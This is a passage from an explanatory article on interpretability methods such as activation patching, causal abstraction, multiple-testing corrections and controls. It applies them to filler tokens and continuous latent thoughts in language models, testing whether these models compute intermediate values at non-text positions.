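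An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited vector still produces A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but it produces a third class, C, when the value is above 0.75. Without the edit, no context value below 1 would produce C.

Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a penalty when they train the direction. They average natural vectors that have the values the edited vector should have, and penalise the edited vector for its distance from this average. For the Mozart question, the natural vectors could come from sums about other people who died at 56, where the number to add is 93. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited vectors closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In artificial tasks, the penalty also helped the learned directions work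 on new classes. But an edited vector that is closer to natural ones may still activate a hidden pathway, and the researchers have no general method for identifying which departures from natural vectors are harmful.

Swapping the whole vector at a dot avoids part of the problem, because the vector comes from a real run. The combination is still unnatural, since the vector comes from the Beethoven run while the question is about Mozart. Researchers should report how far edited activations are from natural ones, compared with how far natural ones are from each other. They should also repeat the swap with other wordings and other numbers to add.

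### Matching a network to an algorithm

Many of these experiments test for causal abstraction, which means that swapping a value inside the network has the same result as swapping the corresponding value in a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm looks up an age and then adds a number. If the target is Mozart's age plus 93 and the donor is Beethoven's age plus 12, replacing Mozart's age with Beethoven's gives 56 + 93 = 149. Swapping the part of the network that supposedly holds the age should also produce 149. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

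The researcher must also say which part of the network corresponds to the age. An alignment map does this by translating the activations into new variables. The researcher swaps the value of one of these variables and translates the result back into activations. DAS uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map's complexity, the test can always succeed. Their theorem has five assumptions:

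- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be assigned to parts of the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption explains why the theorem is plausible. If an activation identifies the whole input, a sufficiently complex map can run the algorithm itself and then choose an activation that produces the required answer. The map then supplies the mechanism that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

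Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like those about John and Mary. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, even though those models couldn't solve the task. A linear map came close to 100% only after the 410-million-parameter model had been trained.

The choice of map also affected where a value seemed to be. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the intermediate results were much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in the first when the maps were linear, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. A claim that a value "becomes available" at a certain layer may therefore depend on how complex a map the researcher allowed.

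The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and a researcher with limited data may be unable to find one that works on new inputs. For one of the proposed algorithms, even the nonlinear maps reached only about 50%. Linear maps can still be informative despite this result, but using only linear maps assumes something about how the network stores information. Ordinary patching of whole positions avoids this problem because it needs no learned map.

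### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may fit, even when there are few candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) summarises work by Méloux and colleagues, who searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including in networks with random weights. Keeping only the simplest explanations sometimes still left more than one.

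Suppose a network adds three numbers and always answers correctly. It might add the first two first, or the last two. Its normal answers are the same either way, but a swap can distinguish the two hypotheses if the numbers are well chosen. In the earlier example, with 4 + 2 + 8 as the target and 3 + 9 + 7 as the donor, both hypotheses predict 20, because 12 + 8 = 4 + 16. With 3 + 9 + 1 as the donor, the first predicts 20 and the second predicts 14. Researchers should choose interventions for which the rival explanations predict different answers, and report every explanation that the results don't rule out.

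*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using a standard analysis, they found brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. The paper repeats the demonstration with an untrained BERT model and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

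Correcting for multiple tests should remove these weak correlations, but the probe may still succeed, so probe results also need to be compared with those from an untrained network. Other comparisons randomise only one block of the network or use a partly trained version. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of matched controls for latent thoughts.

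An untrained network is a much more useful comparison for methods that learn a direction or a map than for a plain swap at the dots. For a plain swap, the comparison is too easy because the untrained network can't answer the question with or without the swap. For a learned direction, if the same training procedure finds an equally effective one in a network with random weights, its success in the real model is weak evidence about what that model learned.

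### Scanning many layers and positions

Suppose a researcher patches 60 layers at 50 positions and tests each result at the 5% level. If none of the patches has a real effect, the expected number of false positives is

$$60 \times 50 \times 0.05 = 150$$

This expectation holds even when the tests aren't independent, and in practice they won't be. The residual stream often changes little from one layer to the next, so a chance result at layer 30 is likely to appear at layers 29 and 31 too. A cluster on the map is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

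Now suppose 100 of the 3,000 patches have real effects and the test detects them all. The other 2,900 give 145 false positives on average, so about 59% of the 245 significant results are wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/3000 \approx 0.000017$. This keeps the chance of any false positives below 5%, but the test can then miss weak effects.

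The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It puts the p-values in order and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{3000} \times 0.05$$

The procedure then accepts the results with the $k$ smallest p-values. If the hundredth smallest p-value is 0.0016, it is below its threshold of 0.00167, so at least 100 results are accepted. The procedure is designed to keep the average proportion of false positives among the accepted results below 5%, although some kinds of dependence between tests require a stricter version. Tanyel and Ayvaz control this proportion across each model's map. They also treat each pair of prompts and its reverse as one unit when estimating uncertainty, because swapping Beethoven into Mozart and Mozart into Beethoven doesn't give two independent observations.

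The strongest result on a map also tends to be exaggerated. If every true effect were 0 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the largest of 3,000 independent estimates would typically be about 0.18. Choosing the position and layer on one half of the data and measuring the effect on the other half corrects this. In this example, the expected effect on the second half is 0. The halves should contain different people, for the same reason that a probe's training and test data should.

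Tiwari and colleagues used this kind of split for the features behind their truth probe. On the second half of the data, removing the features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output changed 12.2% of answers. Removing the same number of features chosen only for their match to the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. The order was the same as before, but the gap between the first two was modest.

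### Controls and a decision rule

Before interpreting any result, the researcher should check that the patching code works. Copying a run's activations back into the same run should change nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying every position at one layer must reproduce the donor run's output if the prompts have the same length and their positions line up. If copying every position from Beethoven's run doesn't give the same scores as that run, apart from rounding, the code has a mistake. The researcher can then move the activations a tenth of the way towards the donor's to see whether the experiment can detect a smaller effect.

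Controls with random directions should use the same number of directions as the real edit, and the random edit should be scaled to the same length. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically captures only about 1/64 of the length of the difference between two runs. Swapping along it without scaling will do almost nothing, which makes any chosen direction look impressive by comparison. A direction found by training also needs a control found by training, because an optimised direction will nearly always outperform a random one.

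To check the choice of positions, the researcher can add an irrelevant passage and compare the effect of intervening on the ten dots with the effect of intervening on random sets of ten tokens from the passage. The passage has to come after the question, because tokens before the first difference between the prompts have identical activations in both runs. If the dots have a larger effect than all of 20 random sets, the p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$. If the random sets have an equally large effect, the effect is not specific to dots.

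It also helps to check that the model still produces a sensible answer. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a changed answer only if the model still replied "True" or "False", and it always did. For the sums, the researcher should record how often the model still answers with a number.

Finally, the researcher should decide what will count as success before looking at the test data. For the dots, the rule might be:

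1. Use the first half of the people to choose one layer, and fix the number of test pairs.
2. On the second half, swap the whole vectors at the ten dots and measure the normalised effect on the donor's answer.
3. Make the use claim only if the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 0.1, the log-probability of the donor's answer rises, and the effect exceeds that of all 20 random sets.
4. If the interval includes values on both sides of 0.1, call the result inconclusive. If it is entirely below 0.1, report that any effect at that layer is smaller than the chosen minimum.

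The 0.1 is a judgement about the smallest effect worth reporting, so the researcher should justify it. Changes made after seeing the data are sometimes reasonable, but researchers should disclose them. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz left Gemma-2-9B out of some checks because it limits its logits in an unusual way, and they say they decided this after seeing its results.

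## Applying the tests to filler tokens

The earliest studies of filler tokens didn't examine activations at all, and only measured whether filler made the answers more accurate.

### Early results

Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no improvement over answering immediately. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether transformers are unable to use filler tokens or whether these models had never learned to.

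"Let's Think Dot by Dot" reports on small Llama models, with four layers and 34 million parameters, trained on a task called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must decide whether it contains three strings whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With lists of 12 three-digit strings, models without filler answered correctly 66% of the time, which is close to guessing on this data. Models given dots as filler answered correctly 100% of the time, despite only a fifth as many passes through the training data. With lists of six, both kinds of model succeeded.

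The dots helped only after training on an unusual mix of examples, half with dots and half with the sum of every pair written out in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues trained models only on examples with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. When they used written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results, the model didn't learn to use the dots in eight of nine training runs. They explain that the model processes all the dots in parallel, so it can learn to use them only from reasoning that splits into independent parts.

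"Let's Think Dot by Dot" tested whether a model does useful work at the dots by freezing a trained model except for its last attention layer, then retraining that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. Because the retrained layer could have done some of the work itself, the paper repeated the test on an easier version of the task that needs no filler, where 2% of the dots were enough.

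*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) applied the logit lens to a model of the same size. In the first two layers, the top tokens at the filler positions were mostly numbers from the missing reasoning. By the last layer, the dot ranked first and the number was often second. This supports only a presence claim, and the model may not have needed its dots. Its lists had seven strings, only one more than Pfau and colleagues' models could handle without filler, and it trained on the kind of written reasoning that usually failed to teach those models to use filler. The numbers in second place may just be a trace of the reasoning the model learned to write in the other half of its training.

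### Gains in recent models

Some larger models now benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems and made it answer immediately. It got 45% right without filler and 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer ($p = 4 \times 10^{-7}$). Dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well, and so did showing the problem five times. Repeating the problem is a different kind of test, though, because the repeated text is relevant to the answer.

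The effect varied a lot between models. On arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5 from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%. Showing Gemini 3 Pro the problem ten times raised its score to 68.3%, so a longer prompt did not in itself lower accuracy. DeepSeek V3, which benefits from dots on the Mozart question, went from 16.7% to 18.0%, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.34$).

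Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with filler tokens on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Many of the models improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect depended on the filler, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. For Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, the kinds of filler that did the most harm without worked examples gave the largest gains with five or ten. All 17 kinds of filler helped the same model count variables, but none helped it with nested arithmetic. With ten worked examples, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. The model had switched from short answers to long ones.

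Filler tokens improved accuracy on multiplication even when they couldn't attend to the question, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model works on the problem at the filler positions. To rule out other causes, researchers have to test what information those positions contain and what the model does with it.

### What extra positions can add

In theory, filler can do only certain kinds of work, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers however long its input is. Researchers compare a transformer to a circuit of fixed depth whose size grows as a polynomial in the input length $n$, and whose gates can check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

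Suppose that a circuit of size $p(n)$ can simulate the model, where $p$ is a polynomial. If the prompt also contains $n^c$ filler tokens, the size becomes

$$p(n + n^c)$$

which is still a polynomial in $n$, and the depth is still fixed. As Pfau and colleagues point out, the model therefore stays within TC⁰. A written chain of thought can take it further, because each written token restarts at the bottom layer. Filler shouldn't allow a model to solve problems that researchers believe to be outside TC⁰, such as checking whether a path connects two points in a network of any size.

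Within TC⁰, filler can still make a large difference. A list of 12 strings in 3SUM has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. The model can use each dot to add one pair of strings in one layer and search for a matching third string in the next. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. Pfau and colleagues describe a general version for problems that involve every combination of $k$ items. Given suitable information about positions, the model can use $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each combination.

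On short questions like the one about Mozart, the dots could let the model retrieve two facts in separate columns or repeat a retrieval several times, but they couldn't add another step after the last layer. The theory is about how difficulty grows with input length, so it can't predict whether the dots will help a particular model on a short question.

### Accuracy on facts and equations

Brauer and colleagues chose four tasks with clear intermediate values. The table gives percent accuracy without filler and with some of the best-performing filler.

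| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

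Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations. For one-fact addition, the researchers kept only facts that the model could usually state when asked directly, so it rarely failed for lack of knowledge. DeepSeek V3 had a small net gain on two-fact addition. With counting as filler, 135 of its 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right, but many others must have changed from right to wrong.

Filler before the question gave no improvement, as expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, because the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to later text. The result also makes it unlikely that a longer prompt is enough by itself to help. However, filler before the question doesn't increase the distance between the question and the answer, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of distance. Scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 points less than ordered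 ones on one-fact addition, perhaps because they are more distracting.

The effect isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on letter positions (43% to 47%) but not on addition. Kimi K2.5 had further training in written reasoning, and it still benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. On systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% after it wrote 25 dots itself and 45.8% after it wrote 25 counting tokens. These figures cover only the 927 of 1,300 attempts in which the model followed the required format, which could bias the comparison.

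### Reading the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values by applying the logit lens at every filler position and layer and checking whether the highest-ranked number was the right one. On two-fact addition, the first addend was easiest to read early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared most strongly in the last layers, just before the answer. The table shows where each value was easiest to read on questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots.

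| Value | Position | Layer | How often it was the top number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second addend | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The Jacobian lens gave the same positions and layers, with accuracy within about two points. Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern. Most of the experiments used models with weights compressed to four bits to save memory. In a less compressed version of DeepSeek V3, the second addend was easiest to read four positions later, so the exact position may not mean much.

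When the model answered incorrectly, the addends were still readable but the sum was not. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. Comparing correct and incorrect answers is almost circular at the answer position, because a model about to write the wrong number will usually rank that number highest in its last layers. The filler positions provide better evidence. In the pooled readings from these positions, the correct sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7% of the questions answered correctly and 2.0% of those answered incorrectly.

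They also tested whether an auditor could recover the intermediate values without seeing the question. They took each token's probability at a given position and layer and subtracted its average over all questions. They then added up these differences across the filler positions and the upper half of the layers, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For DeepSeek V3, Sonnet's first two guesses included the retrieved fact in 94.3% of one-fact questions and were the two addends in 82.3% of two-fact questions. Sonnet was not just guessing what such questions usually contain, because these rates fell to about 1% and zero when it received the token list from a different question in tests with ten dots.

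In a further control, the researchers replaced both addends in the list with random numbers but left the words in place. Sonnet still named both addends 39.2% of the time. It could do this because the list often included the elements' names, or pieces of them. The dots therefore seem to receive information about which elements are in the question, as well as their atomic numbers.

These readings support a presence claim for both models. For the systems of equations, the claim also covers values the model had to calculate. In the example, da is 2 × 51 − 21 = 81, which doesn't appear in the prompt. The corresponding value was among the top two numbers in 82.1% of the equation problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

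### Transplanting the filler

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the filler positions by transplanting parts of the KV cache, replacing the keys and values at those positions in a target run with those from a donor run. They describe these tests only for DeepSeek V3. On one-fact addition, they used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens and made it the model's answer in 13% of pairs. Among pairs where the donor run was correct and the target run was wrong, the model gave the donor's answer in 22%.

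On the systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th in rank, but full swaps were rarer (6.4%). Brauer and colleagues don't say whether these ranks are means or medians. A few pairs with very large changes could dominate a mean, so the share of full swaps is easier to interpret.

They then tested whether the effect came from the positions where the lens could read the values. They used two-fact questions with 50 dots and 405 pairs that differed only in the first element. First, they marked 12 positions where the top number was the first addend in more than 15% of correctly answered questions, at one layer or more. They then transplanted different parts of the filler:

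| Positions transplanted | How far the donor's answer rose |
|---|---|
| All 53 filler positions | 70 places |
| The 12 where the first addend was readable | 65 places |
| The other 41 | 12 places |

The two parts add up to more than the whole because the effects of separate transplants aren't additive. The second addend gave a similar result, with 16 positions accounting for 49 of 58 places. Transplanting the remaining positions almost never produced a full swap for either addend. This comparison is a stronger control than transplanting 12 random dots, because the group with the smaller effect contains more than three times as many positions. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, since changing 41 positions should do more damage than changing 12.

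The transplants provide good evidence that DeepSeek V3 uses information from the filler positions on these tasks. The effect is specific to the donor's question and comes mainly from the positions where the lens finds the relevant value. But most transplants did not produce the donor's answer, so the model must also get information elsewhere, most likely from the question. It also answers 54% of the one-fact questions correctly with no filler, so it does not need the dots for many of them.

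The results are less clear about what information the model uses. The filler positions may contain both "tungsten" and 74, and a transplant replaces everything there. The model could therefore be reading only the element's name from the filler and looking up the number at the answer position. A donor prompt with a question about a different property, like the one about Beethoven's symphonies, would help separate these possibilities. The 53 filler positions also include three besides the 50 dots. These probably include the label "Filler:", so some of the effect may come from the label instead of the dots.

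### Retrieved at the dots or copied to them

None of these tests shows whether the model retrieves the facts at the dots or copies them there from an earlier position.

Some of the readings are consistent with copying. The first addend was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", which comes after the question but before the first dot. At least some of the retrieval may therefore happen before the dots, and the model could then copy the result to them. In the systems of equations, calculating da requires the value of ab, which the prompt states. The given value was among the top five numbers at the filler positions in only 21.9% of problems, compared with 94.8% for the calculated value. If the model did this calculation at the dots, we might expect the given value to appear there more often. The calculated value could instead have come from the end of the equation "da = 2ab − 21", where everything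 needed to work out da is already available.

This is only weak evidence for copying. The researchers read only the upper half of the layers, and the model might use the given value at the dots in earlier layers. The value might also be present in a form that the logit lens can't read.

The attention weights are consistent with both explanations. At layer 40, the answer position gave 15.8% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, it gave 3 to 4% to the question and 13 to 18% to the filler. Filler positions gave 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions gave 19 to 23% to earlier ones at layer 40. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from the question through the filler to the answer. But attention weights show only where a position reads from, so the filler positions could be receiving either the word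 "tungsten" or the finished 74. Some of the shift towards the filler may also come from the softmax dividing its weight among more positions.

The best argument that the model does some computation at the dots is the improvement in accuracy. If the dots only held a copy of a number already available in the question, it isn't obvious why the model would get so many more sums right. The names of the elements also seem to reach the dots, as they must if the retrieval happens there. However, a copy could still help by making the number available at more positions, or by putting it in a form that the answer position can use more easily. The improvement is therefore a reason to test for computation at the dots, but it doesn't show that the computation happens there.

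Brauer and colleagues don't report a route test like the one with Mozart and Chopin, and one is still needed. In this test, only the dots would read the donor's name. If the lookup happens at the dots, the answer should move towards the donor's, and freezing the MLPs at the dots should largely prevent this. On two-fact addition, the label "Filler:" must keep reading the original name, because it may already hold the first addend.

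### Where the model forms the sum

The lens reads the sum best at the answer position because the model is about to write it there, and this would be true wherever the addition happened. The sum was also readable at some filler positions, so the model might do the addition earlier and pass on the result.

The position test suggests that the model usually doesn't do the addition at the dots. Any dots that held only the finished sum should be among the 41 positions where the first addend was not readable, yet transplanting those positions had little effect. The answer position therefore seems to depend mainly on dots that contain the addend, and the addition probably happens after the filler, as in Mamidanna and colleagues' pruned version of Llama, which adds at the last token. But the 12 important positions could also contain the sum alongside the first addend. The donor and target have the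 same second addend, so transplanting either the first addend or the sum would push the model towards the same answer.

A transplant from two donors could show whether the filler passes on the separate addends or their finished sum. Suppose the target prompt adds the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). One donor prompt uses gold and carbon (79 + 6 = 85), and the other uses tungsten and oxygen (74 + 8 = 82). The researcher copies the activations at the positions that hold the first addend from the first donor, and those at the positions that hold the second addend from the second donor, leaving out any positions that hold both. If the answer moves towards 79 + 8 = 87, the model must have added the numbers after the filler, since 87 is not the sum in any of the three prompts. If the filler passes on finished sums, the answer should move towards 85 or 82 instead.

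### End-of-sequence tokens in diffusion models

*Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS* (Breckner and Schuster, 2026) reports a similar set of tests on diffusion language models. A diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blank positions and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, blanks out the rest and repeats until no blanks remain. If the answer is shorter than the available space, the model fills the remainder with end-of-sequence tokens. In the models tested, every position can attend to every other, so the answer positions can use information from the end-of-sequence tokens that follow them.

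The tasks were addition and subtraction problems, small Sudoku puzzles and tracking objects as they move between boxes. More space generally gave better answers, even though the answers did not get longer. But more space also meant more rounds of prediction, so a second experiment fixed the number of blanks and rounds and varied only the number of end-of-sequence tokens after the blanks.

LLaDA1.5 and Dream usually improved with extra tokens. On the box task, most of the gain came with the second extra token. On Sudoku, LLaDA1.5 gained about 10% between one extra token and 128, while Dream gained only 3%. LLaDA2.0 hardly benefited, and with 64 or more extra tokens it began to produce empty answers. Its training had emphasised blocks of text that can't attend to later blocks, so it may never have learned to use padding after the answer.

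Breckner and Schuster then replaced the activations at 16 end-of-sequence tokens with those from a run on a different problem:

| Task | Difference in the donor's problem | LLaDA1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus and minus signs swapped | Mostly gave the donor's answer | Mostly gave neither answer, but the donor's more often than the original |
| Boxes | Question about a different box | Named more objects from the donor's answer than from the original | Same direction, but a weaker effect |
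| Sudoku | A different puzzle | Reported as successful, but unclear | Reported as successful, but unclear |

The Sudoku result is unclear. The paper reports that the patched outputs were more similar to the original answers than to the donor's and treats this as a success, but a successful transfer should make them more similar to the donor's. The sentence may contain a mistake, but as written it counts against the claim. Dream's many wrong arithmetic answers could be partly due to the procedure, because the patched runs predicted everything in a single round, which made the text less grammatical.

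The arithmetic and box results support a use claim for both models, but they are weaker evidence of hidden calculation than the title suggests. In the box task, both prompts describe the same boxes and differ only in which box they ask about. The padding could therefore pass on only the box's number, and the answer positions could look up its contents in the prompt. The arithmetic problems likewise differ only in their signs. For 99 + 18 − 23 = 94, the donor's problem is 99 − 18 + 23 = 104, so copying the two signs would be enough to produce the donor's answer.

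Copying is also harder to rule out in these diffusion models than for DeepSeek V3's dots, which can't attend to the answer position because it comes later. The diffusion models' padding can attend to the positions where the answer will appear, so it may contain a copy of a result the model worked out there. To test for this, a researcher could block this attention in the donor run and then repeat the patch.

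Breckner and Schuster didn't patch LLaDA2.0 because they considered patching infeasible in a model that sends different tokens through different subsets of its MLPs. DeepSeek V3 has the same kind of design, but Brauer and colleagues transplanted its keys and values. The same approach might work for LLaDA2.0, and it would be a useful comparison because this model gained so little from the extra tokens. If patching its padding changed the answer as often as it does in models that gained more, a successful patch would be poor evidence that the padding helps a model solve the problem.

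## Applying the tests to continuous latent thoughts

Unlike dots, latent thoughts give a model extra depth. After six of them, a value could have passed through every layer several times without appearing in the text. This makes it more plausible that the model works on the problem at these positions. But decoding a value from a latent thought is no better evidence that the model uses it than decoding one from a dot.

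### How Coconut and CODI work

Much of the research concerns two training methods, Coconut and CODI. In both, the model reads a question $x$ and then repeats two steps:

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t) \qquad\qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the last-layer vector at the newest position and $e_{t+1}$ is the input at the next position. Coconut feeds $h_t$ back unchanged, while CODI first passes it through a small learned network. After a fixed number of thoughts, often six, the model writes its answer.

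The methods differ mainly in training. Coconut starts with written reasoning and replaces it with latent thoughts in stages. CODI trains a model to answer both after written reasoning and after latent thoughts, and pushes the model's activations just before the answer to be similar in the two cases.

According to Aswal and colleagues, researchers first interpreted Coconut's thoughts as a parallel search and CODI's as a scratchpad. Coconut's test problems consist of statements like "Every A is a B", which form a graph, and the model must find which of two concepts the starting point leads to. Early thoughts seemed to represent several possible next concepts at once, and later ones seemed to narrow these down. CODI's thoughts looked like a scratchpad because researchers could often use the logit lens to decode the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem from them.

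### Intermediate results in CODI

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues provide the best evidence for the scratchpad in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* They trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B that could also answer directly. Both modes used the same weights, so training on written reasoning could not explain a difference between them. Latent thoughts raised accuracy from 36.7% to 41.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and from 67.8% to 83.3% on an easier set. They made almost no difference on commonsense questions (67.2% and 66.9%).

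In one problem, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 others. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. It showed such intermediate values with high probability even on problems the model got wrong.

To test whether the model uses these values, Cywinski and colleagues replaced the vectors with averages from other problems. At the third and fifth positions, averages from problems with the same intermediate values left accuracy unchanged, while averages from problems with different values reduced it. Neither replacement had an effect at the other positions. They also checked whether a new value changed the answer as expected. For example, if the fifth vector passes on 20 instead of 16, the answer to the team problem should be 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the expected answer much more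 often than with random vectors in that position, though only in a minority of cases.

In a further test, they averaged out the numbers in the question, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal runs. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, so the useful information in the vectors was probably the values themselves. The last step of the team problem requires only 8 and 16, yet most of the lost accuracy did not return. The model may also have relied on the question for that step, or the averaged question may have disrupted it.

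These results support the claim that this model uses the intermediate values on templates that always need three steps, but not the claim that it computes them at the vectors where they appear. Cywinski and colleagues noticed that the model could partly work out the intermediate results, and even the final answer, while reading the question, so the 8 at the third vector may be a copy of a value computed earlier.

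### The patterns in matched controls

Even a reliable pattern isn't evidence for a particular mechanism if models without that mechanism also produce it. Aswal and colleagues tested this with matched controls, which are models that lack the proposed mechanism but are otherwise as similar as possible. They trained versions of GPT-2 Small on the graph problems and, separately, on arithmetic:

| Model | Input at the thought positions | Training |
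|---|---|---|
| Coconut | The previous thought | Written steps replaced in stages |
| Pause model | Learned tokens, the same for every question | Same stages as Coconut |
| Disturbed-curriculum model | The previous thought | Like Coconut, but 30% of updates come from a different stage |
| CODI | The previous thought, through a learned network | Matched to written reasoning |

The pause model is the control for recurrence, the feeding back of hidden states. It has the same number of extra positions, but processes them in parallel, as with dots. The researchers also inserted thought positions into the original GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning, then took readings from both. Neither model had been trained with thought positions.

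To test whether the models were searching, they stopped each model after a number of thoughts, gave it the word "Every" and measured the probability it assigned to each concept at the corresponding distance from the starting point. The table shows the percentage of problems in which the highest-ranked concept led to the target.

| Thoughts | Coconut | Pause model | Disturbed curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
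| 1 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 90.7 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 70.9 |

The pause model reproduced Coconut's pattern without any recurrence. Its probabilities also became more concentrated. On a scale where 1 means all the candidates are equally likely, the spread fell from 0.51 to 0.13 in the pause model and from 0.47 to 0.14 in Coconut. The disturbed-curriculum model has recurrence but showed the opposite trend. The pattern seems to depend more on the training stages than on recurrence.

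The early "superposition" of several concepts also involves very little probability. After one thought, the combined probability of all the candidates rounded to zero in both Coconut and the pause model, so the spread only describes how that tiny amount was divided. However, the control doesn't rule out a parallel search in either model, because the pause model could also be searching at its extra positions, within the layers it has.

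The scratchpad pattern also appeared in the controls. In CODI, the logit lens decoded a correct intermediate result 70 to 75% of the time at every second position and less than 1% of the time at the positions in between. The rate also alternated in Coconut and in the model trained only on written reasoning, which had never used latent thoughts (52%, 7%, 41% and 10% at the first four positions). It didn't alternate in the pause model, but the pause model's rate across all positions was higher than CODI's (62.1% against 41.5%). The rate was close to zero in the original GPT-2, so the lens doesn't decode correct intermediate results from every model.

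Aswal and colleagues also argue against an ordered scratchpad, because the first thought often matched the first written step but later thoughts rarely matched their corresponding steps. This test could easily miss a real order. If a model stores its first result at the third vector and its second at the fifth, as Cywinski and colleagues found, the test compares neither result with the correct written step.

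The layout also varies between models. Aswal and colleagues did not find the regular alternation in their CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, although Cywinski and colleagues found a clear pattern in a model with the same base. The discrepancy could come from the training data, the test problems or chance differences between training runs.

### Accuracy without the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time. The table gives accuracy in percent for the GPT-2 models.

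| Model | Graph problems | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut therefore didn't need its latent thoughts to solve the graph problems, even though researchers had observed a search on that task. But on arithmetic, it lost more than three quarters of its correct answers without them.

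The loss may overstate how much of the calculation took place in the thoughts. By the end of training, Coconut had trained on arithmetic only with thoughts present, so removing them also gave it an unfamiliar format. The disturbed-curriculum model kept training on examples from other stages, some with fewer thoughts and more written steps, which may be why it could do without thoughts. Its 39.1% accuracy is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning. The result did not fully carry over to Llama, where removing the thoughts lowered the disturbed-curriculum model's accuracy slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%. Coconut and CODI again lost a lot of accuracy on arithmetic (33.2% to 12.1% and 44.6% to 23.5%) and none on graph problems.

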